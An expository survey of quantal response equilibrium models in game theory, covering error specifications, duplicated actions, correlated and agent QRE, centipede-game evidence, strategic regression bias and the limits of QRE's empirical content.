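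The logit curve passes through p = 5/7 (about 71%), which no power QRE with a common exponent can reach. Under both logit and probit, p peaks at about 73%. For the linear rule, let k be the slope of each player's response. Then p = 1/2 + k(5q − 1) and q = 1/2 + k(1 − 2p), which together give p = 1/2 + 1.5k/(1 + 10k²). This is largest at k = 1/√10, where p is about 74%. Changing the added random terms from Gumbel to normal or uniform therefore makes little difference in this game. Whether players respond to differences or ratios matters more.

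The comparison depends on the units of row's payoffs. Dividing them all by four leaves the Nash equilibrium and every power QRE unchanged. But if both players still share one λ, the peak of the logit curve falls from 73% to 62%, below the highest value under the power rule. Adding a guaranteed payment of 1 to every payoff doesn't change the logit curve, but it moves the power QRE at a = 1 from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.64, 0.45). Before fitting a power QRE, an experimenter who pays people for showing up must therefore decide whether to count that money in the payoffs.

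Payoff units also affect which player appears to make more errors. Dividing row's payoffs by four raises row's logit precision in the third block of Ochs's data from about 0.9 to 3.5, close to column's 3.8. This could mean that people judge payoffs relative to the largest prize they can win. However, in the two earlier blocks, row still looks much noisier than column after the adjustment.

These four rules are only a few of the possible ones. For several games, *S Equilibrium* (2023) plots the logit curve and the full area of equilibria produced by continuous rules that make better actions more likely. In one game, the logit curve passes through the average of the observed choices. Because the curve lies inside the area, this fit doesn't rule out other rules.

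### Whether more sellers raise prices

The choice of rule can reverse the direction of a prediction. Wu studies Bertrand competition, in which firms sell identical goods and buyers take the lowest price. In Wu's market, n sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 100. The cheapest seller sells one unit, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the sale. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, everyone charges zero, however many sellers there are.

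Wu computed the QRE for two to five sellers, with an exponent of 0.15 for the power rule and a precision of 0.15 for logit. Wu started from uniformly random prices and repeatedly calculated the response to the previous distribution until the distribution stopped changing. As the number of sellers rose from two to five, the average price fell from 49.2 to 33.6 under the power rule but rose from 37.8 to 42.5 under logit. Only the directions of these changes can be compared between the two rules, not the price levels, because an exponent of 0.15 and a precision of 0.15 are different quantities.

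We can see why from the first step of the simulation, when all rivals price at random. With one rival, a seller who asks 80 expects to earn 16, and one who asks 95 expects 4.75. With four rivals, these figures drop to 0.13 and 0.0006, because someone else is almost certain to be cheaper. Logit odds depend on the difference between the two payoffs, which has nearly vanished, so the odds of choosing 80 over 95 fall from 5.4:1 to 1.02:1. Under the power rule, the odds depend on the ratio of the payoffs, which has grown from about 3 to more than 200, so they rise from 1.2:1 to 2.2:1. More competition leaves all high prices earning almost nothing, so logit sellers choose among them almost at random. Wu finds that adding sellers shifts logit play from the middle of the price range towards both ends, and that the high end has the greater effect on the average.

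For the power rule there is also a formula, which Michael Baye and John Morgan published in 2004. The probability that a seller asks at most p is

F(p) = 1 − [1 − (p/100)^(1 + a)]^(1/(1 − (n − 1)a)),

provided that a is below 1/(n − 1). Raising n raises F at every price, so prices fall throughout the distribution. As a approaches 1/(n − 1), all prices go to zero. With five sellers, the power QRE therefore approaches the Nash equilibrium at an exponent of only 0.25, whereas a logit QRE approaches it only as λ grows without limit.

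In the published version, *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions* (2019), Bayer, Dong and Wu say more cautiously that additional sellers can raise the average price under logit. They note that researchers may choose between the two rules because one is easier to solve, can handle the payoffs in question or fits better. A choice made for convenience can thus determine whether adding sellers lowers prices in the model. In Wu's own experiments, a learning model fitted better with the power rule than with logit, but every market had two sellers, so the experiments do not test how prices change with the number of sellers.

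### Duplicated actions

The problem with the duplicated bus line comes from a property of logit called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the power rule also has. If actions A and B are equally good, adding an exact copy of B cuts the probability of choosing A from one-half to one-third under either rule. Probit with independent errors of equal size also gives one-third, because three equally good actions are then equally likely to be chosen.

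When one player's choices change, the other players' incentives change too. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, demonstrates this with a coordination game in which the column player has a safe option and payoffs are in cents.

| | Low | High | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 160, 40 |
| **High** | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

The principal branch of the logit QRE leads to the equilibrium in which both players choose High. Listing the safe option twice makes the branch lead instead to the equilibrium in which both choose Low, although the duplicate gives neither player a new choice.

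At λ = 0, the column player chooses at random. The row player then earns 23 cents more from Low than from High if column has one safe strategy, and 58 cents more if column has two, because Low pays row 160 cents whenever column plays safe. Column prefers Low to High only if row plays Low more than two-thirds of the time. With one safe strategy, row never plays Low that often, and column's preference for High leads row to favor High too. With two, row plays Low more than two-thirds of the time while λ is still small, and column then shifts toward Low as well.

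Changing the error distribution will not remove the problem as long as predictions depend smoothly on the payoffs. Hilbe proves that any smooth formula for the row player's behaviour that is unaffected by duplicate columns will, in some games, rank a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the column player does) as the row player's best.

Suppose a formula ignores duplicates, and one column of a game appears three times. If one of row's payoffs rises by a small amount t in one copy, the game consists, apart from duplicates, of the original columns and one altered column. Raising the payoff in two copies produces the same set of columns, so the prediction must be the same. But for small t, the effect of altering two copies is the sum of the effects of altering each one, so each effect must be zero. Altering all three copies then has no effect either, and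 this is equivalent to changing the payoff in the original game. The prediction therefore cannot respond to row's payoffs at all, even when they make one of row's actions dominated.

The theorem does not apply to Nash equilibrium, because its predictions can change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. Hilbe concludes that smooth concepts such as QRE are useful for games with a definite list of actions, as in a laboratory, but unsuitable for theoretical models of situations that can be written down in several ways. Even when an experimenter fixes the list that subjects see, the analyst may have a choice about how to model it, such as whether to treat claims in the traveler's dilemma as multiples of one cent or of ten.

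### Errors that move together

A player who likes one bus line for some unobserved reason will probably like its twin too. The random terms for similar actions should therefore be correlated, and nested logit is the usual way to allow for this. The analyst sorts the actions into groups and gives each group the weight

(Σⱼ exp(λπⱼ/ρ))^ρ,

where the sum runs over the actions in the group and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the random terms are independent and the rule is ordinary logit. As ρ approaches 0, the terms within a group become almost identical. If the group contains B and its copy, its weight is 2^ρ times that of a single B, and the share of the equally good action A is 1/(1 + 2^ρ). This is 1/3 at ρ = 1 and 0.41 at ρ = 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as ρ goes to zero.

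The formula avoids Hilbe's theorem by using information that isn't in the payoffs, namely which actions belong together. Someone has to supply that grouping. This is easy for buses, but it is less clear whether a price of 60 belongs with 50 or with 70, and a different grouping can give a different equilibrium. Each ρ is also another parameter to estimate.

Correlated errors can also violate payoff monotonicity, the condition that a player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Suppose A is worth 0.9, while B and its copy are each worth 1. With λ = 1 and ρ close to zero, the player chooses A 48% of the time and each copy of B only 26%. This is sensible when the grouped actions are copies, but an analyst who is free to group any actions can explain many observed preferences for inferior actions in the same way. If the error distribution is unrestricted, a QRE can fit any choice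 frequencies.

Correlated errors cannot explain some behaviour. In a random utility model, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen if the payoffs stay the same. But in experiments on the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a slightly worse version of it is added. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow for this by adding a bonus to the payoffs of actions that stand out. Different actions may stand out in different games, so the model also needs a theory of which ones do. They propose one based on avoiding regret.

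A newer approach leaves the correlation unspecified. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, consider a retailer who sees only the profit at the price it actually charged. After enough trials, the retailer can learn how profits vary at each price, but not whether a day with high profits at one price would also have had high profits at another, because it never observes two prices on the same day. They prove that no strategy of experimentation can reveal this.

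In this model, each player knows the distribution of each action's random term and considers every joint distribution consistent with them. The player adopts the one that gives the best action, random term included, the highest expected value, and then chooses each action with the probability that it is best under that joint distribution. An equilibrium is again a fixed point, and one has been proved to exist under fairly mild conditions.

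In one example, two equally good actions each have a random term that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. If the two terms are always equal, choosing the action with the larger term adds nothing on average. If they are independent, it adds about 0.17. The optimist assumes that whenever one term is in the upper half of its range, the other is in the lower half, so choosing the larger adds 0.25 on average.

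If the individual terms follow an exponential distribution, this procedure gives exactly the logit rule, so choices that follow logit are not evidence that the underlying errors are independent. If the terms are uniform, players never choose sufficiently bad actions, whereas logit gives every action a positive probability at any finite λ.

Gui and Taşkesen illustrate the difference with a train worth 1 and a growing number of identical buses worth 0.9. At λ = 1, logit gives the train 52% of choices when there is one bus, 10% when there are ten, and almost none when there are thousands. Uniform terms with a range of 1 give it 55% with one bus, 18% with ten, and never less than 10%. Uniform terms therefore limit how much identical buses reduce the train's share, but they do not remove the effect. If the train and buses are equally good, adding a second bus still cuts the train's share from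 1/2 to 1/3, as it does under logit. These comparisons are calculations on constructed examples, so they do not show that people are optimistic in this way.

### Errors from small samples

Players may also make mistakes because they have seen too little of how others behave. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) models a large population in which each person observes the actions of k randomly chosen others. The person treats this sample as the whole population, works out the payoffs, and applies the logit rule. In equilibrium, the resulting choices have the same distribution as the actions from which the samples are drawn.

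One of Osawa's examples is a coordination game that pays 2 if both players choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 2, and nothing otherwise. If half the population plays action 1, it pays 0.5 more on average than action 2. With a precision of λ = 4, fully informed players would choose action 1 88% of the time, but players who each observe five others choose it only 73% of the time. Some samples make action 1 look better than it is and others make it look worse, but these errors don't cancel, because the probability of choosing action 1 can rise at most 12 points above 88% and can fall much further. An analyst who assumed full information would infer from the 73% that λ is about 2, half its true value.

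Osawa shows that when samples are large, the equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit QRE of a game whose payoffs are slightly adjusted in two ways. Actions whose estimated payoffs vary more from sample to sample, relative to the alternatives, gain a "variance premium", because under the exponential formula an overestimate adds more weight than an equal underestimate removes. If payoffs are not linear in the population shares, the average estimate is biased, which adds a "curvature premium". In linear games with two actions, the net effect always favours the worse action.

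The errors here are correlated even though the analyst hasn't grouped the actions, because a player estimates every payoff from the same sample. In the coordination game, a sample with too many people playing action 1 makes action 1 look better than it is and action 2 look worse. The game's payoffs determine how the errors are correlated.

Very small samples can change the number of equilibria. At λ = 4, the coordination game has three ordinary logit QRE, in which about 2%, 24% and almost 100% of players choose action 1. If each player observes one other person, there is only one equilibrium, in which 98% choose action 1. The overall probability of action 1 is then an average of the responses to the two possible observations, weighted by the share of players choosing each action. This probability is linear in the share choosing action 1 and equals that share at only one point. Osawa proves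 that samples of one give a unique equilibrium in every single-population game of this kind, and that samples of two do so when there are two actions. In two-action coordination games that satisfy a further condition on the payoffs, the equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant one as the logit noise vanishes.

### Dependence between players

All the rules so far assume that the players' choices are independent. A QRE predicts how often row plays Up and how often column plays Left, and the product of the two is the predicted frequency of Up-Left. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) drop this assumption in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

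Zhao and colleagues start from correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying. Zhao and colleagues allow some expected gain from disobedience, up to a limit called the slack. Many distributions usually satisfy this condition, so they select the one with the highest entropy, which is always unique. If the slack is large enough, the prediction is that all combinations are equally likely, and if it is zero, the prediction is the most random correlated equilibrium.

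Correlated QRE fit better on average than logit QRE across twelve two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with human subjects. Fit was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed frequencies are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence averaged 0.0040 for correlated QRE and 0.0093 for logit QRE. In nine of the twelve games, correlated QRE had the lowest divergence of all the models compared.

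Much of this gain may come from flexibility. The version that scored 0.0040 has a separate slack for each action of each player, or four parameters in a two-by-two game. The four observed frequencies add up to one, so only three of them are independent. Logit QRE has one parameter. With a single slack for everyone, correlated QRE scores 0.0072, still better than logit but by a much smaller margin. All these figures measure fit to the data used for estimation, not accuracy in predicting new data.

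It is also unclear why people who choose separately, without a mediator, would make correlated choices. Pooling could make their choices look correlated, because the fitted frequencies are averages over groups of subjects. Suppose that in half of the groups row plays Up and column plays Left 80% of the time, and that in the other half they each do so only 20% of the time. Up-Left then occurs in 34% of the pooled observations, although independent play at the overall rates of 50% would give 25%. A model that allows correlation would fit these data better even if every pair of players chose independently.

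Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six of OpenAI's language models. Correlated QRE fitted play between the models slightly better than logit QRE did, with an average divergence of 0.235 against 0.243. Logit QRE fitted the human–AI data better, with 0.089 against 0.100. Zhao and colleagues constructed those data by multiplying the separate choice frequencies of people and models, which makes the two players' choices independent. In games with more actions, logit QRE also fitted better in some comparisons where nearly all play fell on a single combination of actions, a case in which selecting the most random distribution is a disadvantage.

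## Errors in whole strategies, in single moves and in private payoffs

In the games so far, each player has acted once, at the same time as the others. When players move in turn, the analyst must also decide where to include errors in the model. A player might err when choosing a complete plan before the game starts, or make separate errors at each move.

The choice among these kinds of error can reverse a prediction. In one deterrence game, an attacker either keeps the status quo or attacks. After an attack, the defender either resists, which means war, or capitulates. The attacker gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from capitulation and −10 from war. The defender's payoff is 3 higher from capitulating than from war. If both players maximized their payoffs without error, the attacker would attack and the defender would capitulate.

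Suppose instead that both follow the logit rule with λ = 1. If errors occur in whole plans, the defender decides in advance how to answer an attack, so the expected loss from planning to resist is 3 multiplied by the probability of an attack. When attacks are rare, this loss is close to zero, and the defender plans to resist about half the time. Attacking then has a low expected payoff, so attacks stay rare. In the QRE, the attacker attacks 1.2% of the time. If errors occur in single moves, the defender chooses after the attack, when resisting reduces the defender's payoff by the full 3, and resists only 5% of the time. The attacker then attacks 62% of the time.

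### Agent QRE

McKelvey and Palfrey developed the version with errors in single moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). They called it agent QRE because it treats each of a player's moves as the decision of a separate agent, who shares the player's payoffs but has new random terms. At each move, the agent calculates the expected payoff of every available action, given that the game has reached that point, and chooses according to the quantal response function. These expected payoffs account for errors at all later moves, including the player's own. The player knows how likely the later errors are but not which ones will happen.

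If everyone can see all earlier moves, we can solve the game backwards from the last move. Every action has a positive probability, so play can reach every point in the game. Goeree and colleagues note that this removes the need for standard theory's extra assumptions about what players believe after a move that should never happen. As λ goes to infinity, agent QRE approaches a sequential equilibrium, in which every move is a best response given the player's beliefs, even at points that equilibrium play never reaches. In almost all games, the logit version selects just one of these equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey found that this selection predicted behaviour in signaling experiments, in which one player's action can reveal private information, even where it conflicted with more standard ways of choosing among equilibria.

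### One choice or two

A logit player who makes a single choice among three equally good options, A, B and C, picks each with probability 1/3. Suppose the player instead chooses first between A and "not A", and then, after "not A", between B and C. B and C are equally good, so the player picks each half the time at the second step. "Not A" has the same expected payoff as A, so the player picks it half the time too. The probabilities are now 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, at any λ.

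The outcomes are the same in both versions, the player learns nothing between the two steps, and nobody else acts. Many game theorists hold that people should play equivalent descriptions of a game alike, as perfect maximizers do. Agent QRE breaks this principle, and the effect isn't limited to ties. If A and B are worth 1, C is worth 0 and λ = 1, a player making a single choice picks A and B 42% of the time each. With two steps, the player picks A 57% of the time and B only 32%. This distortion resembles the one caused by duplicated actions, but it comes from dividing a decision into steps.

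Real people may be sensitive to such differences too. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the predictions of agent QRE match some findings by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, who studied games that differed only in these supposedly inessential ways. An experimenter decides how many steps a laboratory game has, but someone who studies wars or mergers has to guess the number.

The result also depends on what players know about their own later random terms. *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models* (Signorino 2003) shows that if a single decision-maker knows all of them from the start, the order of the steps makes no difference. The player chooses the best of the three totals, so the probabilities return to 1/3 each.

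They also return to 1/3 if the player will discover the terms later and values them as real tastes. "Not A" then has an extra benefit, because the player can later pick whichever of B and C turns out more appealing. With Gumbel terms this benefit is worth (ln 2)/λ, which raises the probability of "not A" from 1/2 to 2/3. Agent QRE leaves the benefit out. This is reasonable if the random terms are mistakes, since players don't expect to benefit from their own mistakes, but it is hard to justify if the terms are tastes. The two interpretations are mathematically the same for a single simultaneous choice, but they can give different predictions when there are successive moves.

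### The centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey applied agent QRE to the data from their 1992 experiment, *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. In the four-move version, player 1 can take 40 cents and leave 10 for player 2, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the chance to take the larger one. Player 2 can take 80 cents at the second move, player 1 can take $1.60 at the third, and player 2 can take $3.20 at the fourth. If nobody takes, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60. The six-move version continues the doubling for two more moves.

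*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You*, a 1994 article in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the experiment. It had 138 student subjects in seven sessions, some with higher stakes. Each first mover met each second mover in the session exactly once, so nobody could exploit what they had learned about a particular opponent. Only one subject took at every opportunity.

Solving the four-move game at the estimated precision, 1.70 per dollar, shows how agent QRE explains the passing. At the last move, taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so player 2 takes 94% of the time. A pass there would pay $6.40 to player 1, so the 6% chance of one raises player 1's expected payoff from passing at the third move from $0.80 to $1.15. Taking is still worth more, at $1.60, and player 1 takes 68% of the time. At the second move, passing is worth $1.25 and taking $0.80, so player 2 takes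 32% of the time. At the first move, passing is worth $1.06 and taking $0.40, so player 1 takes 25% of the time.

McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) corrected some of their published estimates in an erratum. The table compares the observed rates of taking with those under agent QRE, two rival models from the erratum, and a power-rule version that Goeree and colleagues fitted.

| Game and move | Observed | Agent QRE (logit) | Private payoffs | Agent QRE with constant passers | Agent QRE (power) |
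|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves: 1 | 7% | 25% | 21% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 30% | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 68% | 78% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 69% |
| Six moves: 1 | 1% | 24% | 19% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 21% | 24% | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 53% | 48% | 44% | 54% | 27% |
| 5 | 73% | 84% | 81% | 87% | 37% |
| 6 | 85% | 98% | 98% | 93% | 69% |

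Logit agent QRE correctly predicts that taking increases towards the end of the game, but it predicts far too much taking at the first move and too much at the last. It also needs a different precision for each game, 1.70 for the four-move game and 0.61 for the six-move game, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

The stakes probably explain part of this difference. The last four moves of the longer game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four. Under logit this has the same effect as quadrupling λ, so a precision of 1.70 would make player 2 take more than 99.99% of the time at the sixth move. The students took somewhat more often in the high-payoff version, but far less often than that. The power rule predicts the same probabilities for both sets of moves, so Goeree and colleagues could fit both games with a single exponent of 1.16. But it predicts much too little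 taking in the middle of the short game and towards the end of the long one.

Klaus Zauner's rival model puts the random terms in the players' privately known payoffs instead of in their moves. It fits both games better than logit agent QRE does. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed data, is 6.6 points higher in the four-move game and 27.6 points higher in the six-move game. But its predictions differ from those of agent QRE by only a few percentage points, and it also predicts too much taking at the start.

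Adding a small share of players who always pass, 4% in the short game and 3% in the long one, improves the fit much more. With this one extra parameter, the log-likelihood of logit agent QRE rises by 22 points in the short game and 80 in the long one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gain of more than two points, although this comparison treats the decisions as independent even though each student made several. A few constant passers have a large effect because everyone else can profit by passing early in case their opponent is one. Passing also makes a selfish player look like a constant passer, which encourages the opponent to pass.

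McKelvey and Palfrey had explained the original data this way in 1992, and regarded the constant passers as altruists who wanted the pot to grow. They and Mark Fey then designed a centipede game in which altruism gives no reason to pass, because the sum of the two players' pots never changes. The pots start out equal. The first pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other, and each later pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. A selfish player and one who wants an equal split should both take at once. Engineering & Science reports nine sessions with six-move and ten-move versions, in which more than half of the games went past the first move. After that, the rate of taking rose rapidly, and all the games ended early.

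QRE fitted this behaviour too, so errors can produce passing without altruism. McKelvey and Palfrey also concluded in 1998 that agent QRE could explain the behaviour they had attributed to altruists in the original game. The corrected estimates only partly support this conclusion. Errors explain why taking becomes more common, but the model must still include the constant passers to explain why almost nobody took at the first move.

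Another difficulty is that player 1 usually took at the third move of the four-move game, although passing paid more on average. Player 2 passed at the last move in about a quarter of the games that got there, so passing at the third move was worth about $2.18 to player 1, compared with $1.60 for taking. Player 1 still took 64% of the time. This violates payoff monotonicity if players care only about expected money and know how often others pass. However, only 57 games reached the last move, and the two actions would have been equally good if player 2 had taken 86% of the time instead of 75%. Chance or risk aversion may therefore account for the discrepancy.

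Other researchers explain centipede play without an equilibrium. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *Level-k analysis of experimental centipede games*, model people's first plays by assuming that players reason only a limited number of steps ahead. Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, find that no single model fits everyone, since limited reasoning describes some subjects and QRE describes others.

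### Mistakes in moves and private payoffs

Signorino asks when it matters whether random terms belong to moves or to payoffs. In the deterrence game, let r be the probability that the defender resists. Let C, W and S be the attacker's payoffs from capitulation, war and the status quo, and let all random terms be independent and normal with standard deviation s. If players make mistakes in their moves, the probability of an attack is

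Φ( [(1 − r)C + rW − S] / (√2·s) ).

If players instead have private information about their own payoffs, the numerator stays the same but the denominator becomes s√(1 + r² + (1 − r)²). The random term in the attacker's payoff from war is now weighted by the probability of war. When r is 1/2, the attacker's choice contains 13% less noise than under mistakes in moves. When the attacker is certain how the defender will respond, the two formulas agree.

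Signorino also considers a case in which the players know each other's payoffs exactly, and only the analyst does not. The attacker then knows whether the defender will resist, so the probability of an attack is

(1 − r)Φ( (C − S)/(√2·s) ) + rΦ( (W − S)/(√2·s) ).

This difference is much larger. In one of Signorino's examples, the attacker has the same payoffs as before (0, 1 and −10), but the defender prefers capitulation to war by only 0.5. With s = 1, the defender resists 36% of the time. The attacker attacks 1.8% of the time if players make mistakes in their moves, 0.8% if they have private payoffs, and 49% if only the analyst is uninformed. An attacker who is unsure of the response faces a 36% risk of losing 10 and almost always stays out. An attacker who knows the response usually attacks when the defender will give in. As s shrinks, the probability of attack approaches 1 in all three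 models. But an attacker who is unsure attacks more than half the time only when the risk of resistance is below one in eleven, which requires s below about 0.26.

Signorino simulated 2,500 datasets of 2,000 observations each from the version with private payoffs and fitted all three models to them. The model with mistakes in moves recovered the payoffs and the outcome probabilities almost as well as the true model did. The model in which only the analyst is uninformed was sometimes far off, and its largest errors grew as the random terms became less important relative to the observed payoffs. In a game this small, then, the choice between mistakes and private payoffs matters little, but the analyst does need to know whether the players are uncertain about each other. Signorino expects the choice between mistakes and private payoffs to matter more in games with more moves. The centipede estimates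 are consistent with this, since the gap in fit between Zauner's model and agent QRE was larger in the six-move game.

All the versions with uncertain players assume that the random terms are independent from one move to the next, so a player's move reveals nothing about what that player will do later. This is reasonable for slips, but a player who acts on a lasting private motive does reveal something about later moves, as players who always pass in the centipede game do.

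### Ordinary regressions on strategic data

Political scientists often study wars, vetoes and similar events with an ordinary logit regression, in which the probability of the event depends on a weighted sum of variables that might matter. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, examine what happens to this regression if agent QRE in the deterrence game generated the data.

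Let the attacker's payoff be x from capitulation, y from war and 0 from the status quo. Let the defender's payoff be z from war and 0 from capitulation. With λ = 1, the defender resists with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the logarithm of the odds of an attack is

(1 − r)x + ry.

When z is near zero, r is approximately 1/2 + z/4. Substituting this gives

x/2 + y/2 + z(y − x)/4.

An ordinary regression has separate terms for x, y and z but no products of them, so it omits the last term and higher-order terms. Because the omitted terms depend on the same variables as the included ones, omitting them generally biases the estimated coefficients, and more data does not remove the bias.

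The coefficient on z is the most distorted. A defender who values war more is more likely to resist, which deters attackers who prefer capitulation to war but encourages those who prefer war. The regression has only one coefficient for both effects, and its sign depends on whether y or x is larger on average. If the averages are equal, the effects cancel and the defender's payoff appears irrelevant.

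Signorino and Yilmaz confirmed this by simulation. They drew x, y and z evenly from −2 to 2, generated 2,000 observations, fitted both models, and repeated this 2,000 times. On average, the strategic model recovered the true payoff weights of 1. Ordinary logit gave 0.000 for z and 0.49 for both x and y, which is about right for the average effects of x and y because each outcome follows about half of all attacks. Yet with y = 0, raising z from −2 to 2 lowers the true probability of an attack from 85% to 56% when x = 2, and raises it from 15% to 44% when x = −2. In simulations with a wider range of values, the probabilities from ordinary logit were sometimes off by more than 0.4.

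They also warn that the regression can give z the opposite of its true effect. How serious this is depends on what the analyst wants to know. If attackers mostly prefer capitulation, a negative coefficient correctly describes the average effect of z on attacks. But it would be wrong to apply that coefficient to attackers who prefer war, or to conclude from it that z lowers the defender's own payoff from war.

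Data that record only whether a war occurred are even harder to interpret, because a war requires both an attack and resistance. Suppose the attacker gets 4 from capitulation and −4 from war. As z rises from −2 to 0 to 2, the probability of war goes from 11% to 25% and then down to 4%. It rises at first because the defender resists more often, then falls because the attacker stays away more often, so no single coefficient can describe the effect of z.

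Signorino and Yilmaz considered adding squares and products of the variables to the regression. With six variables, this requires 28 parameters, and adding third-order terms raises the total to 84. Signorino (2002) found that ignoring strategic interaction distorts results more than ignoring correlation between the random terms, except when states know almost nothing about each other's preferences.

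Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn (2007), in *In Defense of Comparative Statics*, proposed a simpler remedy, which is to derive from the theory how a change in each variable should affect behaviour and then test those predictions with ordinary estimators. In the example above, the theory predicts that z deters attackers who prefer capitulation and encourages those who prefer war. A regression that includes the product of z and (y − x), or treats the two groups separately, can test this. In *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007), Signorino accepted that strategic models can be analysed this way but disputed several of their claims about its advantages.

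Testing the direction of an effect doesn't require knowing the exact distribution of the random terms, so choosing wrongly between logit and probit does less harm. Estimating the full strategic model also gives the players' payoffs and the probability of each outcome, but these estimates depend on specifying the order of moves and the source of error correctly.

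## What the model rules out, and what it takes to rule anything out

A prediction about the direction of an effect may not need an exact error distribution, but it does need some restriction on the errors. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that QRE without such a restriction rules out almost nothing. For any single game and any pattern of play in which every player chooses every action with positive probability, some error structure makes that pattern a QRE.

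The theorem holds even if every random term must have an average of zero and a player's random terms must either be independent of each other or all have the same distribution. It doesn't hold if they must satisfy both of the last two conditions. Because the theorem applies to the true choice probabilities, collecting more data on the same game doesn't help.

### Errors that fit any choice

Suppose a player chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2. Goeree and colleagues use these payoffs to show how to build errors that make the player choose the worse action as often as we like, and we will aim for 90% of the time.

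We start with random terms that are independent but have different distributions. Let the better action's term always be zero. Let the worse action's term be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that its average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0. Nine times in ten, the worse action appears to be worth 3 and the better one 2, so the player chooses the worse one. The rest of the time, the worse action appears to be worth −17. The player therefore overrates it a little on most occasions and underrates it enormously on a few. (Strictly, QRE requires random terms with a density, which these lack. Haile and his co-authors showed in an earlier draft that mixtures of normal distributions can match the same probabilities exactly.)

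We can also reach 90% with random terms that have the same distribution but are not independent. For example, the terms could be read from a circular dial marked from −10 to 10, with two pointers. The first pointer stops at a random place and gives the better action's term. The second always stops two units further round and gives the worse action's term. Each pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, so both terms are uniform between −10 and 10. On 90% of spins, the worse action's term is 2 higher, which more than makes up for its lower payoff. On the other 10%, the second pointer has passed 10 and started again from −10, so the worse action's term is 18 lower.

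In both cases, the worse action has the larger random term 90% of the time. An average of zero doesn't prevent this, because a few very low draws can offset many slightly high ones.

Both methods work for any number of actions. Suppose we want a player to choose three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With independent terms, we make the first action's term so large that the player chooses this action whenever the term is positive and rejects it whenever the term is negative. We make the second action's term smaller, but still much larger than the payoff differences, so that its sign determines whether a player who rejects the first action chooses the second. The first term is positive with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6, since 60% of the remaining half is 30%. The player chooses the third action the rest of the time. With identical terms, we put three pointers on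 one dial and space them so that the gaps give the probabilities we want. The dial must be large enough for the gaps to outweigh any difference in payoffs.

Expected payoffs in a game depend on how the opponents play, so once we pick the pattern of play we want, every expected payoff is a known number and we can construct each player's errors separately. In the asymmetric matching pennies game, suppose we want row to play Up only 10% of the time and column to play Left 90% of the time. Up is then worth 3.6 to row and Down is worth 0.1. If Up's random term is zero and Down's is +4 with probability 0.9 and −36 with probability 0.1, row plays Down 90% of the time. For column, Left is worth 0.9 and Right is worth 0.1. If Right's random term is zero and Left's is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, column plays Left 90% of the time. This pattern of play is a QRE, even though row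 usually chooses Down when Up is worth 36 times as much.

The theorem is a bigger problem when researchers don't know the payoffs, as is usual outside the laboratory. If every set of payoffs is compatible with every pattern of play, researchers can learn nothing about the payoffs from play in a single game. The same is true of one person's choices from a single list of options. Economists who estimate tastes from choices generally avoid the problem by observing choices from different lists, or between options with different characteristics, and by making assumptions about how the errors vary with these changes.

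The one prediction QRE still makes in a single game is that players' choices are independent if their random terms are. Haile and colleagues note that researchers could test this but often make the test impossible by pooling the data from all players in a symmetric game.

### How much logit restricts play

Most applications assume that a player's random terms are both independent and identically distributed, and the theorem doesn't cover this case. Under that assumption, each of two random terms is equally likely to be the larger, so the worse of two actions can't be the more likely choice.

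Logit restricts play further. In a game where two players have three actions each, four numbers describe play, two for each player, because each player's probabilities add up to one. A logit QRE with a common λ determines all four from one parameter, so the possible outcomes form a curve, or a few curves, in four-dimensional space, and most conceivable data would lie far from them.

Haile and colleagues say that their result is a criticism of judging QRE by how well it fits, not of QRE itself. In 2004, for example, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong wrote that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash". How impressive this is depends on which other results the model could have explained equally well.

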